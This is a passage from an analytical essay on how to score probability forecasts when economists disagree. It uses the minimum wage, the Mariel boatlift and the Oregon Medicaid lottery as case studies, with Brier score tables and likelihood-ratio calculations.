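Replies came quickly, many on social media. City Journal reports that the economist Jonathan Roth suspects the problem with pre-trends is bigger than it appears in the paper's charts, so jobs in the states that raised their minimums may already have been falling behind before the increases. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez find such a decline in some of their estimates. They attribute it to earlier increases in the same states, and it disappears when they exclude increases that came soon after another.

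Dube presents the opposing case in its simplest form in *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*. Since 2013, 30 states have raised their minimums above the federal $7.25 and 20 have not. By 2023–2025, restaurant pay had grown about 7.7% more in the 30 states than in the 20, and restaurant jobs per resident had grown 0.3% more, give or take 3.3%. Comparing neighbouring counties gives a change in jobs of −0.5%, and a synthetic control gives −0.6%.

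These figures divide by population and give large states more weight, which are two of the disputed choices. Dube also shows results for the 12 states in the group that voted for Donald Trump in 2024, which excludes California and New York. In those states, pay rose by about 6% and the estimated change in jobs was −0.8%, plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. This weakens the claim that California and New York produce the whole result. But the interval extends to a 3.7% loss of jobs, or an own-wage elasticity of about −0.6. The elasticities that Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez find without California and New York fall within that range, so Dube's data don't refute them.

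### California's $20 fast-food wage

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. This is close to an ideal case for scoring a forecast, because the law took effect on a known date, the rise was large, at 25%, and the industry keeps good records. Suppose a forecaster had beforehand put a 30% chance on the law cutting fast-food employment by at least 2% after one year.

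*Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) uses two government datasets. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) counts people on employers' payrolls, and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) come from records that link workers to employers. The median estimate after one year is a fall in employment of 3% in the QCEW and 1.5% in the QWI. After two years, it is a fall of about 3.5% in both.

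*Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube 2026) finds, using QCEW data up to the third quarter of 2025, that the law raised fast-food wages by about 7%. Ordinary difference-in-differences gives an own-wage elasticity of −0.19. A method that reweights the comparison states to match California's path before the law gives −0.04. With a 7% wage gain, these elasticities imply employment losses of about 1.3% and 0.3%.

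Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, whose findings are the most favourable to the law, estimates that weekly wages for eligible workers rose by 11% and employment did not fall (Fortune, 2026).

| Reference estimate | Change in fast-food jobs | A fall of at least 2%? | Brier score for 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clemens and colleagues, QCEW, one year | −3% | Yes | 0.49 |
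| Clemens and colleagues, QWI, one year | −1.5% | No | 0.09 |
| Dube, difference-in-differences | about −1.3% | No | 0.09 |
| Dube, reweighted comparison states | about −0.3% | No | 0.09 |
| Reich | No fall | No | 0.09 |

Four of the five rows favour the forecaster, but several use the same records, so the five aren't independent. Dube's data also run to about 18 months after the rise, so they would not count under a strictly worded one-year question.

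The choice of reference can also reverse a ranking. A rival who had said 60% would score 0.16 using the QCEW estimate, much better than the 30% forecaster, but 0.36 using the QWI estimate, which is much worse. The same research team produced both estimates for the same law and period.

Dube finds that far fewer workers left their jobs after the rise, and thinks this helps explain why the QCEW shows larger losses than the other data. The QCEW counts everyone who was on the payroll during a given pay period. If one cook quits on Tuesday and another starts on Thursday, it can count one position as two people. When fewer cooks quit, the count falls even if every kitchen has as many staff as before. A forecaster who used "jobs" to mean positions could fairly object to a score based on the QCEW.

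By the second year, Clemens and colleagues' two datasets agree, and the remaining disagreement is about how fast-food employment in California would have changed without the law. Two reasonable adjustments for the state's earlier employment path move the estimated loss in opposite directions. Before the law, fast-food employment had been growing slightly faster in California than elsewhere. According to a Cato Institute brief on an earlier version of Clemens and colleagues' study, allowing for this growth raises the estimated loss from 2.7% to 3.2%. Dube's adjustment uses different comparison states and data going back to 2015, and it reduces the estimated loss.

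Even the effect on prices is in dispute. Reich estimates it at about 1.5%. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices*, estimate it at 3.3% to 3.6%, but their figure covers restaurant meals of all kinds in four Californian cities and the surrounding areas.

The debate was still going in the autumn of 2026. *We've Got You Covered* (Melo, Neumark and colleagues, 2026) took it up in September at the level of individual establishments. *We Just Created More Than 1,000 Synthetic Controls* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) followed in October. Its title suggests that a single law allows a great many defensible comparisons.

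Still, the two sides' estimates are closer than their headlines. If wages rose by 7% and jobs fell by 3.5%, the own-wage elasticity is −0.5, and fast-food workers as a group earned about 3% more than they would have without the law. On Dube's figures, they earned about 6% or 7% more. By every estimate here, forecasts that the law would destroy a tenth of California's fast-food jobs were wrong, as were forecasts that it would lower the workers' combined earnings.

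### What has narrowed and what has not

The range of believable estimates for moderate rises in the minimum wage is now fairly small. For a 10% rise, economists defend estimates for restaurant jobs that run from about no change to a loss of a little over 2%. In the 1990s, the estimates for New Jersey alone, scaled to a rise of the same size, ran from a gain of 7% to a loss of 2%. Most of the narrowing has been at the top, since hardly anyone now expects a moderate rise to create as many jobs as the New Jersey survey suggested. The lower end is about where Brown, Gilroy and Kohen put it in 1982, although they were writing about teenagers.

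One can therefore score some credences on moderate rises today without taking sides. The claim that a 10% rise cuts restaurant jobs by more than 5% is false on any of the reference estimates above, so all the camps would agree that a model is wrong to give it 40%. The minimum wage claim that opened this report, which gave a 70% chance of some reduction in employment, is harder to score because researchers still dispute the sign of the effect, and most of these studies cannot detect an effect as small as half a per cent.

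Experts whose estimates of job losses differ only slightly can also disagree widely about whether the policy works. The same 10% rise lifts average restaurant pay by about 1.4%, because many workers already earn more than the new minimum. Workers as a group keep that whole gain if jobs don't change, but lose more than they gain if jobs fall by 2%. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's own-wage elasticities for restaurants in the 138 rises range from −0.57 to −1.44, compared with Dube and Lindner's −0.03, so the experts would still fall on opposite sides of a threshold at −0.5.

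The effects of large minimum wage increases are the least settled. Clemens and Strain's pre-committed study found that large increases cut employment among young people without a high school diploma by 3.4 percentage points. Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations*, studied fast-food restaurants in places where the minimum rose to $15 over seven years. They found substantial pay growth and no job losses, and even job gains in the tight labour market after the pandemic. They argue that employers had the power to hold down wages, so when the law raised pay, fewer workers quit and vacancies became easier to fill.

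The two findings may not conflict. A restaurant that has to pay $15 an hour can keep the same number of staff but hire more experienced people. Its records would show no job losses, even though teenagers who have left school would find it harder to get work. A single probability about "jobs" could not then be right for both the restaurants and these teenagers.

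## Why do economists still disagree about the Mariel boatlift?

Economists who study the Mariel boatlift have only one event in one city to examine, while those who study the minimum wage get new evidence whenever another state passes a law. On 20 April 1980, Fidel Castro announced that Cubans could leave for the United States from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 went, most of them within six weeks, and the majority settled in Miami. They increased the city's workforce by 7% or 8%. About 60% of them had not finished high school, so the number of workers without a diploma rose by more, about 18%.

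If immigration lowers the wages of similar workers, the Mariel boatlift should have lowered them in Miami. Comparing cities with many and few immigrants is usually a poor way to test this, because immigrants tend to choose cities where pay is high, and because workers and firms later move in response, which spreads the effect across the country. The Mariel migrants went to Miami mainly because the Cuban Americans who organized the boats lived nearby, and they arrived too quickly for workers or firms to adjust beforehand.

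David Card, who later co-wrote the New Jersey minimum wage study, was the first to use the boatlift this way. In *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (1989), he compared the wages and unemployment of non-Cuban workers in Miami from 1979 to 1985 with those in Atlanta, Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa–St. Petersburg. He found that the boatlift had virtually no effect on either, even for less-skilled workers. Ethan Lewis suggested in *How Did the Miami Labor Market Absorb the Mariel Immigrants?* (2004) that this may be because employers switched to methods that use more unskilled labour. After the boatlift, fewer people used computers at work in Miami than in cities that had been similar before it.

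Card's margins of error were too narrow because he treated each worker as an independent observation. A local slump lowers pay for everyone in Miami at once, and interviewing more people there doesn't average it away.

### Twenty men a year

George Borjas pointed out in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017) that nobody had checked what happened to the workers most like the newcomers. Card had reported separately on black workers without a high school diploma, but not on everyone without one. Borjas looked at non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59 without a diploma, and estimated that their wages fell by 10% to 30% relative to other cities over the six years after the boatlift. The gap had closed by 1990.

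Borjas also objected to Card's comparison cities. Card chose them partly because their employment growth resembled Miami's between 1976 and 1984, a period that includes four years after the boatlift. If the boatlift hurt Miami, this method would tend to pick cities that something else had hurt, which would hide part of the damage. In the years just before the boatlift, employment grew by about 15% in Miami and 7% in Card's four cities.

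The wage figures come from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Every March, respondents report what they earned in the previous year. Since 1979, a larger sample, spread over the whole year, has also reported current pay. Borjas estimates that men's wages fell by 24% to 30% in the March data but by only 7% to 14% in the year-round data.

The March data contain, on average, fewer than 20 of these men in Miami each year. If individual wages typically differ from the group's average by about 50%, the average for 17 men has a standard error of about 12%. The difference between two such years has a standard error of about 17%, so chance alone could easily produce an apparent fall of a quarter. Pooling several years before and after the boatlift reduces the standard error of the difference to about 8%. A fall of 24% to 30% is then too large to be sampling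 error, provided the survey sampled the same population throughout.

### A different set of workers and cities

Peri and Yasenov reached the opposite conclusion in *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave* (2015, final version 2019). They included men and women aged 19 to 65 and Hispanic workers other than Cubans, which gave them about three times as many people. They compared Miami with a synthetic control matched to it from the early 1970s to 1979. For weekly wages, the control was 44% New Orleans, 30% New York and 25% Baltimore. Borjas also used a synthetic control, but he matched it on the last few years before the boatlift, and the largest weights went to Anaheim, Rochester and San Diego.

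The table compares their estimates for workers without a diploma, each relative to a synthetic control.

| Study and data | Workers surveyed in Miami per year | Period | Change in wages | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borjas, March | About 20 | 1981–86 | −29% | −39% to −17% |
| Borjas, year-round | About 45 | 1981–86 | −14% | −19% to −10% |
| Peri and Yasenov, March | About 60 | 1981–83 | −10% | −22% to +2% |
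| Peri and Yasenov, year-round | About 140 | 1981–82 | −1.5% | −9% to +7% |

The intervals are probably too narrow, for reasons both papers acknowledge. Peri and Yasenov also compared Miami's gap with the gaps they got by treating each of the other cities as if it had received a boatlift. Those gaps ranged from about −20% to +20%, so a real effect of 5% or 6% would be hard to detect with this method.

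Peri and Yasenov's best argument concerns the years before 1980. Miami's employment growth ranked 9th of 32 cities over the two years that Borjas used, but 19th if the period starts a year earlier, and 25th over 1972–79. Its wage growth over 1972–79 was the lowest of the 32. If low-skilled workers' pay in Miami was already falling behind, comparing Miami with booming Californian cities would make a decline that began long before the boatlift look like an effect of it.

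They also show how much each choice matters. They start from a version of Borjas's March estimate for 1981–83, a fall of 28%. Adding the data from before 1977 reduces the fall to 22%. Removing Borjas's smoothing, which averaged neighbouring years, reduces it to 14% and doubles its standard error. Using their own choice of workers and comparison cities reduces it to 10%.

Borjas compared Miami with every possible group of four cities from the 43 available, 123,410 groups in all. On average, wages in Miami fell by 25% relative to the comparison cities in the March data and by 8% in the year-round data, and nearly all the March results were statistically significant. So the choice of cities can't explain the March result by itself. But all the comparisons use the same Miami sample, so a problem in that sample would affect every one of them.

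Borjas also has a serious objection to the larger sample. By 1990, about half of the non-Cuban Hispanic workers it adds were immigrants who had arrived during the 1980s, usually on very low pay. They lowered average wages in comparison cities such as Los Angeles, which would make a fall in Miami's wages harder to see. Adding women creates a similar problem, because women's share of the workforce grew much faster in some cities than in others. Peri and Yasenov adjusted for sex, age and ethnicity, and separately examined non-Hispanic men in the year-round data. They still found no fall between 1980 and 1983. These results answer much of the objection, although their group of men included ages that Borjas leaves out.

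### Who answered the survey?

Michael Clemens (not the minimum wage researcher) and Jennifer Hunt thought both sides had overlooked a change in the data. In *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves* (2017), they found that the black share of Borjas's March sample in Miami jumped from 36% to 63% in a single year and later reached 91%. The sample was so small that the jump was from roughly 8 black men out of 22 to 11 out of 17. There was no such jump in the comparison cities or in Card's broader group of workers.

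Black men in this Miami sample earned about 39% less than the others. The first jump alone would therefore lower the average wage by about 12%, and the rise to 91% would lower it by about 23%, even if nobody's pay had changed. In the year-round data, the shift and Borjas's estimate were both about a third as large. When Clemens and Hunt controlled for race, Miami's relative fall disappeared.

They suggest two main causes. The first is that the Census Bureau was under political pressure to stop missing poor black men. The second is that some 15,000 Haitians reached Miami by boat in 1980, up from at most about 3,000 a year before. Almost none of these Haitians had a high school diploma, and because they weren't Hispanic, Borjas's sample could include them.

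Borjas replied in a 2019 article subtitled *The Role of Race* that the jump in the black share of the sample came too early. It appears in the March 1980 survey, which covered 1979 earnings and took place before the first boat left. Between 1979 and 1983 the average wage fell by about 37%, but the black share barely changed (63.0% and 63.4%), so it can't explain the fall.

This is Borjas's strongest argument, and it rules out the simplest version of Clemens and Hunt's explanation for those four years, but it has two weaknesses. First, it compares only 17 men with 18. In the year-round data, which have about 50 men in each year, the average wage fell 11% from 1979 to 1983, returned to its 1979 level by 1985, and then dropped by about a fifth in 1986. Second, if recent Haitian arrivals replaced longer-settled black residents in the sample, the average wage would fall without any change in the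 black share. The survey did not record country of birth until 1994, so no reanalysis of it can tell the two groups apart.

Borjas then dropped the data from before 1979, which removes the jump. The March estimates for 1981–83 still range from a 13% fall to a 20% fall, depending on the comparison cities, with standard errors of 5 to 10 points. The estimates for 1984–86 are larger but less trustworthy, because the black share rose again in those years.

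Adjusting for race directly does not settle the disagreement either. For 1984–86, Borjas's race-adjusted estimates run from a fall of 29% to a rise of 1%. The rise comes from a model that lets the pay gap between black and white workers differ by city, education and age in every year. Borjas argues that this model removes part of the effect it should measure. Suppose the boatlift cut white workers' pay by 5% and black workers' pay by 35%, and each group is half the workforce. The true average fall is 20%, but the model adjusts for the wider racial gap and so gives an estimate of 5%. Borjas's objection is sound if the boatlift widened the gap, but the adjustment is correct if the gap widened because of a change in who answered the survey.

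There are reasons besides a shortage of data to doubt that the boatlift caused a large fall in wages. Clemens and Hunt note that nobody has found an effect on unemployment, on Hispanic workers, or on workers with only a high school diploma, although about two in five of the migrants had one. The Cuban share of Miami's least-educated population was back to its earlier level by 1985, yet the wage gap Borjas found was then near its widest. Borjas concedes that textbook theory predicts the largest effect at the start, and suggests that wages may take years to adjust. Miami also had deadly riots in May 1980 and a booming drug trade, and their effects would be hard to separate from the boatlift's with a survey of any size.

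Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger warned in 1999 that comparing Miami with other cities can mislead. Their example was a second boatlift, in 1994, which the United States diverted to Guantánamo Bay. Black unemployment in Miami rose by 6.3 percentage points relative to Card's comparison cities, although the migrants had apparently never arrived. The example is now in dispute, because Borjas found in later census data that many of them did reach the United States.

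The evidence makes a 30% fall in wages unlikely, because that estimate depends on the March data and on a sample whose make-up changed. It doesn't rule out a fall of 5% or even 10%. Peri and Yasenov say they can't exclude a fall of 3% or 4%, and their intervals include larger ones.

### Israel and France

Miami provides only one observation, but other sudden migrations might provide more. Between 1990 and 1994, immigrants from the former Soviet Union increased Israel's population by 12%. Rachel Friedberg compared occupations that received many of these immigrants with occupations that received few, and found no harm to Israeli workers. She used the immigrants' previous jobs to predict which occupations they would enter. Hunt had earlier studied the 1962 migration from Algeria to France, and found a small increase in unemployment among workers already in France.

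Borjas and Joan Monras reanalysed both cases and found larger harms. They used the number of earlier immigrants in each group to predict the number of newcomers, and divided both by the number of native workers in the group. Clemens and Hunt object that dividing two unrelated numbers by the same third number can make them move together. Storks per woman will correlate with babies per woman across regions, because both are high where there are few women. Hunt was defending her own earlier result. When she and Clemens replaced the numbers of earlier immigrants with random numbers, they got similar results. When they corrected for the shared divisor, the estimates returned to roughly what Friedberg and Hunt had found.

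Neither the Israeli study nor Borjas and Monras's reanalysis of the French case estimates what happens to the pay of the least-educated workers in one city after a sudden influx of people like them. The Israeli study compares occupations across a whole country over several years, and the French reanalysis covers employment but not wages. It's reasonable to adjust a probability about immigration in general based on these studies, but they can't resolve a question about Miami.

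### One forecast, settled three times

Suppose that in 1991 two forecasters estimated the probability that the boatlift had lowered the wages of Miami's non-Cuban workers without a diploma by at least 5% over the five years after it. One said 20% and the other said 70%. The table shows their Brier scores if each study's main estimate is taken as the answer.

| Settled in | Reference estimate | Fall of at least 5%? | Score for 20% | Score for 70% |
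| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | Card | No | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 2017 | Borjas | Yes | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 2017 | Peri and Yasenov | No | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 2019 | Clemens and Hunt | No | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 2019 | Borjas, March data, adjusted for race but without the fullest model | Yes | 0.64 | 0.09 |

In 1995 hardly anyone would have objected to the first row. Peri and Yasenov describe Card's paper as the accepted account of the boatlift for 25 years. But Card had not reported the wages of this group as a whole, so a careful judge in 1995 would have left the question open. The accepted answer was about less-skilled workers more broadly, and Borjas reopened the matter by asking about a narrower group.

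By the end of 2017, a forecast's score depended on which paper the judge preferred, and it still does. Relying on the latest journal article would not have helped, because in 2019 the *ILR Review* published both Clemens and Hunt's critique and Borjas's reply. In the published version of their critique, Clemens and Hunt (2019) more cautiously attribute the conflict to "certain very small subsamples". Anyone scoring forecasts needs to decide beforehand whether a reversal like this changes old scores.

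Waiting won't give forecasters more data, as it could for a new minimum wage law, because nobody can go back and interview more Miami workers about their pay in 1981. Old records can help a little. Borjas and three co-authors counted help-wanted advertisements in the *Miami Herald* and found that they fell considerably after the boatlift relative to other cities. These counts don't depend on who answered a household survey, so they avoid the dispute over race. But they measure vacancies instead of wages, and the riots could also have reduced vacancies. Mariel should count as one event in a forecaster's record, however many papers economists write about it.

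## Why did a randomized trial only partly settle what Medicaid does?

The disputes over the minimum wage and the Mariel boatlift are mostly about which places to compare. Oregon avoided that problem in 2008, when it held a lottery for spots in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The winners were chosen at random, so the losers are a fair comparison group. But people still disagreed about the results for physical health.

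Oregon was short of money in 2004 and stopped admitting new members to this part of Medicaid, which covers poor adults who qualify for no other public insurance. In early 2008 it could afford about 10,000 more people and opened a waiting list for five weeks. *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2012) reports that 89,824 people signed up and that the state selected 35,169 of them by lottery between March and September. Winners gained only the right to apply. About 60% sent back the forms, and the state turned down about half of those, mostly because their recent income was above the poverty line, then $10,400 a year for a single person. About 30% of the winners enrolled.

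### From winning to coverage

Comparing the lottery winners who enrolled with the losers would undo the randomization, because people who fill in the forms differ from people who don't. When Finkelstein and her co-authors ignored the lottery and compared insured people with uninsured ones, insurance appeared to make health worse, presumably because sick people try harder to get it.

They therefore compared all the winners, enrolled or not, with all the losers, and divided the difference by the effect of winning on coverage. For example, winning raised the chance of a hospital stay by 0.54 percentage points and the chance of having had Medicaid by 25.6 points. The effect of coverage is then

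0.54 / 0.256 ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

The estimate assumes that winning the lottery affects people only through coverage. Winners were 1.7 percentage points more likely to receive food stamps, but the extra benefits came to less than half a per cent of income. The estimate applies to the people who got Medicaid because they won, who were somewhat older and in worse health than the rest of the lottery list.

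Dividing by about a quarter also makes the standard error about four times as large, and offsetting that takes sixteen times as many people. So although 12,229 people took part in the study's interviews and health checks, its estimates are only about as precise as those from a trial of 700 people in which every lottery winner gets coverage and no loser does.

### What the lottery showed

The table combines three sets of results. Finkelstein and her co-authors used hospital and credit records from the first year or so. Baicker, Taubman and colleagues (2013), in *The Oregon Experiment*, interviewed and examined people in the Portland area about two years after the lottery. Taubman, Allen and colleagues (2014), in *Medicaid Increases Emergency Department Use*, used the records of 12 Portland-area hospitals.

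| Outcome | Lottery losers | Effect of coverage | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any hospital stay | 6.7% | +2.1 points | 0.6 to 3.6 |
| Doctor's office visits per year | 5.5 | +2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| Medical bill sent to a collection agency | 28.1% | −6.4 points | −9.5 to −3.3 |
| Medical costs above 30% of income | 5.5% | −4.5 points | −8.3 to −0.7 |
| Positive screening for depression | 30.0% | −9.2 points | −16.7 to −1.6 |
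| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 119.3 | −0.5 | −3.0 to 1.9 |
| High blood pressure | 16.3% | −1.3 points | −7.2 to 4.5 |
| High total cholesterol | 14.1% | −2.4 points | −7.8 to 2.9 |
| Glycated haemoglobin (average blood sugar) | 5.3% | +0.01 points | −0.09 to 0.11 |
| Emergency visits over 18 months | 1.02 | +0.41 | 0.17 to 0.65 |

The lottery established that, for this group, Medicaid increased the use of care, protected people from ruinous bills and reduced depression, though the size of the effect on depression is very uncertain.

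The trial also showed that Medicaid increased emergency room visits by about 40%, although policymakers had often argued that it would reduce them by giving people a regular doctor. But the answer depended on the data used. In Baicker and colleagues' interviews, people reported only 0.09 more emergency visits a year, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.42.

Coverage raised the share of people who called their health good or better by 13 percentage points, but much of that gain may have been relief at having insurance. In a survey about a month after the state approved their coverage, lottery winners already reported about two-thirds of the later average improvement in health, even though they hadn't yet used any more care.

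### "No effect" or "too few people to tell"?

Reports disagreed about what the 2013 results showed for blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar. The Lund Report, an Oregon health news site, ran a headline that read "no improvement shown" in physical health. Mother Jones' *Followup* argued that the study was too small and that Medicaid had more likely than not improved health.

The intervals support the second reading for modest improvements. The interval for the prevalence of high blood pressure runs from a fall of nearly half (7 percentage points from a base of 16 percent) to a rise of more than a quarter. The interval for average blood pressure is narrower, but the average is less sensitive to improvement because most participants started with normal pressure. If coverage had lowered systolic pressure by 10 mm Hg in everyone with a high reading, the average would have fallen by only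 1.6 mm Hg, well inside the interval.

The trial could rule out very large improvements in physical health. Baicker and colleagues combined age, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and smoking into a predicted ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which averaged 8.2%. They could rule out a drop of more than a fifth in that risk, so anyone who had expected Medicaid to transform the physical health of poor adults within two years was wrong.

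A result that isn't statistically significant can still be informative if its confidence interval is narrow enough. *The Effect of Medicaid on Crime* (Finkelstein, Miller and Baicker) found no significant effect on criminal charges or convictions in the same lottery, but its intervals exclude most of the reductions in crime that earlier non-randomized studies had reported. The intervals for physical health exclude much less of what a reasonable person might have predicted.

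Researchers have since looked for people whose gains might not show up in the averages. *The High-benefit Approach* describes a reanalysis that used machine learning to sort participants by likely benefit and found a group whose blood pressure improved. This is worth following up, but Baicker and colleagues found no significant improvement in either of the two groups they had chosen in advance, people aged 50 and over and people with earlier diagnoses.

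### How far should the blood-sugar result move a credence?

Blood sugar is the best case for judging how useful a partial answer is, because other evidence indicates how large an effect to expect. Medicaid raised the share of people taking diabetes medication by 5.4 percentage points. In clinical trials, such drugs lower glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar, by about 1 percentage point. If an extra 5.4% of the group takes them, the group's average should fall by about 0.05 points.

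The estimate was a rise of 0.01. The 95% interval is 0.20 wide, so the standard error s is 0.20/3.92 ≈ 0.051. If errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood of an estimate x when the true effect is μ is proportional to

exp(−(x − μ)² / 2s²).

With x = 0.01, this gives 0.98 if the true effect is zero and 0.50 if it is −0.05, so the result is about twice as likely under no effect as under the expected effect. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the old odds of no effect against the expected effect by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

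Suppose a forecaster gave 70% to the expected fall and 30% to no effect. The odds were 7 to 3, or 2.33. Dividing by 1.96 gives odds of 1.19, or a 54% probability of the expected fall. A forecaster who started at 90% should move to 82%, and one who started at 50% should move to 34%. Treating the question as resolved would instead move all three to nearly zero.

The study was unlikely to give a clearer answer. If the true effect were −0.05, a trial with this standard error would show a statistically significant fall only about one time in six. Raising that chance to four in five would require about 100,000 health checks, more than the number of people on the waiting list.

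The ratio depends on how large a fall counts as an effect. Against a fall of 0.15 points, the same estimate favours zero by more than 130 to 1. The expected fall of 0.05 is uncertain because the interval for the increase in medication runs from 1.4 to 9.5 points. If the increase was 1.4 points, the ratio is only about 1.1, because the expected fall is then close to zero. If it was 9.5 points, the ratio is about 8. Baicker and colleagues had not planned the medication analysis in advance, so a forecaster could not have included that figure in a question written before the results came out.

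By the same measure, the trial nearly settled whether Medicaid increases emergency visits. The estimated increase of 0.41 visits, with a standard error of 0.12, favours a rise of 0.2 visits (about 20%) over no effect by about 74 to 1. A forecaster who had given that rise a 30% probability should move to 97%.

### Does Medicaid save lives?

The lottery provided almost no information about Medicaid's effect on deaths, because only 0.8% of the losers died in about 16 months. Finkelstein and her co-authors estimate that coverage raised the chance of survival by 0.13 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.27, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise in deaths of about half to a fall of more than three-quarters. Economists had to look for larger groups to get a more precise estimate.

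Sarah Miller, Norman Johnson and Laura Wherry compared states that extended Medicaid to nearly all poor adults under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, with states that did not. They linked survey answers to death and Medicaid records for people aged 55 to 64, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *NBER Studies Look at Medicaid Expansion and Mortality* (2021). They found that annual mortality fell by about 9% in the states that expanded Medicaid. This result directly addresses the question that the Oregon trial left open, but it covers only people near retirement and depends on the two groups of states being comparable.

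Jacob Goldin, Ithai Lurie and Janet McCubbin used a randomized experiment in which the US tax authority sent letters about insurance to 3.9 million households that had paid a penalty for being uninsured. Other such households, chosen at random, got no letter. The letters led more people to get coverage, and among those aged 45 to 64 there was about one fewer death over two years for every 1,650 people who were sent a letter. The experiment is good evidence that insurance can prevent deaths in middle age. But many of the newly insured bought private plans, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Medicaid.

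Wyse and Meyer (2023) point out in *Saved by Medicaid* that both studies had wide intervals and could not detect an effect among low-income adults as a whole. They linked the 2010 census to tax, Medicaid and death records for 37 million low-income adults aged 19 to 59, and followed a preregistered analysis plan. In states that expanded Medicaid, enrolment rose by 12 percentage points and mortality fell by 2.5% (interval 0.4% to 4.4%). Dividing the fall in mortality by the rise in enrolment, as in Oregon, gives a fall of about 21% for the people who enrolled. The revised version, a 2025 working paper, has the same main estimates. UChicago News' *New Research Shows Medicaid Expansion Reduced Mortality* puts the total at about 27,400 lives saved between 2010 and 2022.

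By the same arithmetic, with a standard error of about 1 point, the data can favour an effect over no effect by at most about 21 to 1, whatever size of effect the forecaster expected. That could raise a credence of 70% to 98%. But the calculation assumes that mortality in the two groups of states would have moved in parallel without the expansion, and there is some reason to doubt that. NBER's *Medicaid's Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* describes a chart in which the estimates were already around −2% in the two years before expansion. They then fell to about −6% by the seventh year, and this later decline is better evidence of an effect than the first year's −2.5%.

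Newer research has studied people who lose coverage. Low-income people on Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled Americans, can lose a subsidy for prescription drugs when they lose Medicaid. *Research Memo*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that losing the subsidy causes about 13 additional deaths a year per 1,000 people in one such group. Most of the Oregon participants were younger and had no Medicare, so this estimate can't resolve a question about them.

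The claim that Medicaid reduces deaths among low-income adults now deserves a high probability, though the size of the reduction is still uncertain. None of these mortality studies resolves the original questions about blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar. Wyse and Meyer's death records don't give the cause of death, so the forecaster who lowered their probability on blood sugar from 70% to 54% has little reason to raise it again.

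In one study of community health centres, included in the systematic review *Association of Economic Policies With Hypertension Management and Control*, Medicaid expansion increased the share of hypertensive patients with controlled blood pressure by 2.1 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 4.0. Oregon's trial could not have detected a gain that small. But the health centre study was not randomized, and it covers only people who were already visiting a clinic.

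### One state, one period, two years

The people on Oregon's list had chosen to sign up, and they may have expected to gain more from insurance than people who hadn't. Compared with low-income uninsured people nationally, the share of white people on the list was about 15 points higher, and the share of black people was about 15 points lower. The lottery took place during a deep recession. It insured too few people to crowd doctors' waiting rooms or persuade hospitals to build new clinics, as a national expansion might.

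Studies of Medicaid's effect on emergency visits have reached different results. In Oregon's lottery, Medicaid coverage increased visits, and *Effect of Medicaid Coverage on ED Use* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2016) found that the increase lasted at least two years. *Association of Medicaid Expansion With Emergency Department Visits by Medical Urgency* (Giannouchos, Ukert and Andrews, 2022) examined 80.6 million visits in four states and found that visits per resident fell in the states that expanded Medicaid, relative to those that did not. This comparison is more open to bias than a lottery, but it covers a much larger expansion in a later period.

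The trial's short horizon is the hardest limit to overcome. Participants who gained coverage through the lottery had it for an average of 17 months before the health checks, a short time for preventing heart disease. The gap in coverage between winners and losers was also shrinking. Winning raised the chance of having had Medicaid at some point by 26 percentage points, but by the end of September 2009 winners were only 15 points more likely to be enrolled, partly because members had to prove every six months that they still qualified. In 2014 Oregon opened Medicaid to nearly all low-income adults, including people who had lost the lottery, so the experiment can't compare ten years of coverage with ten years without it.

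## Which later evidence deserves to count as the answer?

As the Mariel forecasts showed, a judge who chooses among conflicting studies after reading them can choose which forecaster wins, so it's safer to commit to a kind of evidence beforehand. The main candidates are a meta-analysis, a replication, a project in which many teams analyse the same data, and an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together.

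### Meta-analyses and missing studies

A meta-analysis averages the available studies, which may not be a fair sample of the studies people ran. Journals tend to prefer statistically significant results, and researchers often don't write up the others, a pattern called publication bias. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) found that about 90% of the 3,066 results they counted in 200 papers were significant.

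Suppose a job-training programme raises employment by 1 percentage point, and journals publish a study only if it finds a significant gain. If the true effect is μ and a study's standard error is s, the average published estimate is

μ + s × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), with a = 1.96 − μ/s,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Small studies with a standard error of 1 point get published only if they find a gain above 1.96 points, and their published average is 2.5. Large studies with a standard error of 0.3 points are nearly always significant, and they average about 1.05.

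Meta-analysts use this pattern to correct for the bias. One method fits a straight line to the estimates and their standard errors, and takes the line's value where the standard error is zero. Here that gives an effect of 0.4 points, when the true effect is 1. A common variant uses the square of the standard error and gives 0.9. Another method estimates how much less often insignificant results are published than significant ones, and gives extra weight to the insignificant results that were published. If there are hardly any of those, it has little data to use.

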